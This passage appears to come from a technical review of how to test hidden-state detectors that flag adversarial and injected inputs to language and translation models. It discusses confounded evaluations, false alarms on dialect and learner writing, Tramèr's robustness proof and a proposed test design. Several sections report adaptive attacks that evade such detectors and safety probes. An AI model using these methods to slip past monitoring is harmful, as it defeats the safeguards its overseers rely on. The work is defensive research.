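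The change in length is enough to identify the adversarial text, but a detector in use has no clean version for comparison. This result therefore shows a flaw in the test and doesn't provide a better detector. A more useful control is to insert harmless text of about the same length. With this control, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.36, which means they usually gave harmless insertions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. There were only 20 test cases of each kind, but these results provide no evidence that the probes detected malicious content.

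A detector can learn to recognise a text's topic or source instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Many datasets were entirely benign or entirely malicious, so a probe could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Leaving whole datasets out of training and taking benign and attacked texts from the same source are both good controls.

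As another control, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, turned harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe still flagged 79% of the harmless versions, but only 4% after a language model had rephrased them. The probe had evidently learned how the requests in that dataset were phrased.

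If only the attacked texts contain spelling errors, the detector may learn to flag typos. This could have happened in the tests on attacks that slow translation models down. To control for it, researchers can make the same number of random edits to benign sentences and keep the ones that the model still translates well. The benign set should also include people's real spelling mistakes, since they follow different patterns from random edits.

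**Copies of one text** can also inflate results if they are split between sets, so an original and all its attacked versions belong in the same set, as in Raina and Gales's tests. Near-duplicates should be kept together too. Shire and Kim did this for groups of similar prompts in the second part of their study, but across the whole study, eight pairs that differed only in capitals or spacing still ended up in different sets.

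Testing a detector only on successful attacks usually makes detection look easier. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and a detector catches 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Its detection rate is 90% if the test leaves out the failures and 41% if it includes them. Both numbers are useful, so researchers should report detection rates for successful and failed attacks separately.

Measuring a detector's reliability in use requires an accurate way to tell whether an attack worked. In jailbreak research, researchers often use an automatic judge to classify answers as harmful or not. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that one such judge had marked as harmful, only 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on.

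### Who gets the false alarms

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose 5% of a translator's users write in a dialect, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their texts but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.975%, which meets a 1% target. Yet the dialect writers get about half of all the false alarms, and one who translates 20 messages a day will have about two wrongly flagged.

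False positives are a particular concern for language learners and people who write in dialect, because their spelling and word choice may differ from those in the texts used to fit the detector. Direct evidence is hard to find, since studies of hidden-state detectors rarely, if ever, report false positives by group of writer.

The closest test is the speaking exam that Raina and Gales used, whose candidates had a range of levels of English. The F1 score of 0.99 implies at most about six false alarms on 202 genuine transcripts. This suggests that a detector can work well on learners' English when it is trained on learners' English, but does not show how well it would work on learners' English if it were trained on edited news. Raina and Gales also did not break down the errors by level, so most of the false alarms could have come from the weakest speakers.

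Wang and colleagues found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

A higher threshold for text with many spelling mistakes would reduce false alarms on learners' writing, but attackers could then misspell words on purpose to qualify for it. Adding learner and dialect writing to the benign training data avoids this loophole.

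### Attackers who know the detector

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who knows how the detector works searches for text that fools both the model and the detector. A detector's success against ordinary attacks is weak evidence that it will catch adaptive ones.

Raina and Gales tested a simple version on their encoder-only classifiers by rerunning the same attacks but rejecting any word that made the probe flag the text. The table shows how often the attacks caused a misclassification, or how much they raised the exam score.

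| Dataset | Ignoring the detector | Avoiding the detector |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 70% | 19% |
| Twitter | 77% | 23% |
| AG News | 65% | 16% |
| DBpedia | 52% | 14% |
| Speaking test | +0.51 points | +0.23 points |

The attacks on the four classification datasets kept between a quarter and a third of their strength, and the one on the speaking test kept almost half. The detector therefore made attacking harder, though a fifth of the IMDB attacks still worked and went undetected. A more thorough search might find more successful attacks, so these numbers are a lower limit on what an attacker could do. Attackers have completely evaded other detectors, including the middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of 300 adapted ones.

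There is also a theoretical reason to doubt claims of very robust detection. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for a text $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every text within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

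Suppose a sentiment detector is robust to any four word replacements, and an attacker replaces two words of a positive review. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the attacked review. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the review, search through every text that differs from the attacked review by at most two words, until the detector accepts one.
3. Use the label of the accepted text.

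The search always succeeds, because the original review is among the candidates and the detector accepts it. The label is also always right, because every candidate is within four words of the original: it differs from the attacked review by at most two words, and the attacked review differs from the original by two. At that distance, the detector must either reject the candidate or label it correctly. Robust detection at distance 4 therefore gives robust classification at distance 2.

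The classifier is far too slow to run in practice. For a review of 20 words and a vocabulary of 50,000, step 2 could involve about 475 billion texts. It is still useful for checking published claims. Tramèr examined 14 image detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time. One claim implied 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced the best known classifier to 30%. Most of those detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so the most likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have defeated them. This inference also assumes that unlimited computing time is not enough to make a classifier much more robust, which is plausible but unproven.

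The proof requires a correct label for each input, a guarantee against every change within the distance, and a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C). Counting replaced words satisfies this inequality, so the result applies to some text classifiers.

It fits other attacks on text less well. Attackers often have to preserve the meaning, and a chain of close synonyms can end far from where it started. For example, "sound" is close to "solid" and "solid" is close to "hard", but "sound advice" doesn't mean "hard advice". Many similarity scores for text also violate the triangle inequality.

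The theorem fits translation worst because an input has no single correct translation, so a version for translation models would need a different definition of a correct answer. That version would also apply only to detectors that are claimed to withstand every allowed attack. Most studies of hidden-state detectors report results on a fixed set of attacks, which is a much weaker claim.

### An adequate test for an encoder-decoder model

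A good test could use a translator such as T5Gemma. Researchers would split the original sentences into three sets, for training the detector, setting its threshold and testing it, before creating the attacked versions. The attacks should include misspellings, synonyms, edits that prolong the output, and injected instructions. Each type should be left out of training in turn, since a detector trained on misspellings can fail on word replacements.

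The benign test set needs several parts:

- the originals of the attacked sentences
- originals with harmless additions as long as the injected instructions
- originals with random typos that do little harm to the translation
- documents that properly contain instructions, such as recipes
- writing by learners and dialect speakers

The researchers should set one threshold on a realistic mixture of benign text and report the false positive rate separately for each part of the mixture. Ten false alarms in 10,000 texts from one part would put that part's true rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. Fewer attacks are needed, since 400 of each type would be enough to estimate the share caught to within about five percentage points.

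Every sentence should get an encoder score before generation and a decoder score during it. The decoder needs a false-alarm limit for the whole output, because every step can raise a false alarm. If each step had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 26% of benign 30-token translations would raise at least one. Dang and colleagues avoided this in their tests of chat models by choosing thresholds so that at most 5% of benign training outputs raised any alarm within 32 steps.

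Flagging a prompt when either score crosses its threshold also raises the false-positive rate. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three signals that each flagged 5% of benign prompts together flagged about 14%. A fair comparison at a 1% false-positive rate should test the encoder alone at 1%, the decoder alone at 1%, and both together at 0.5% each, so that the combined rate cannot exceed 1% on the data used to set the thresholds. It should also include a classifier that reads only the text and another that uses only its length, each limited to 1%.

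For each type of attack, the main result would be the share caught at that limit, with successful and failed attempts counted separately. The researchers should then have a separate team adapt the attacks to the finished detector, and should report the share of attempts that both escape detection and still ruin the translation.
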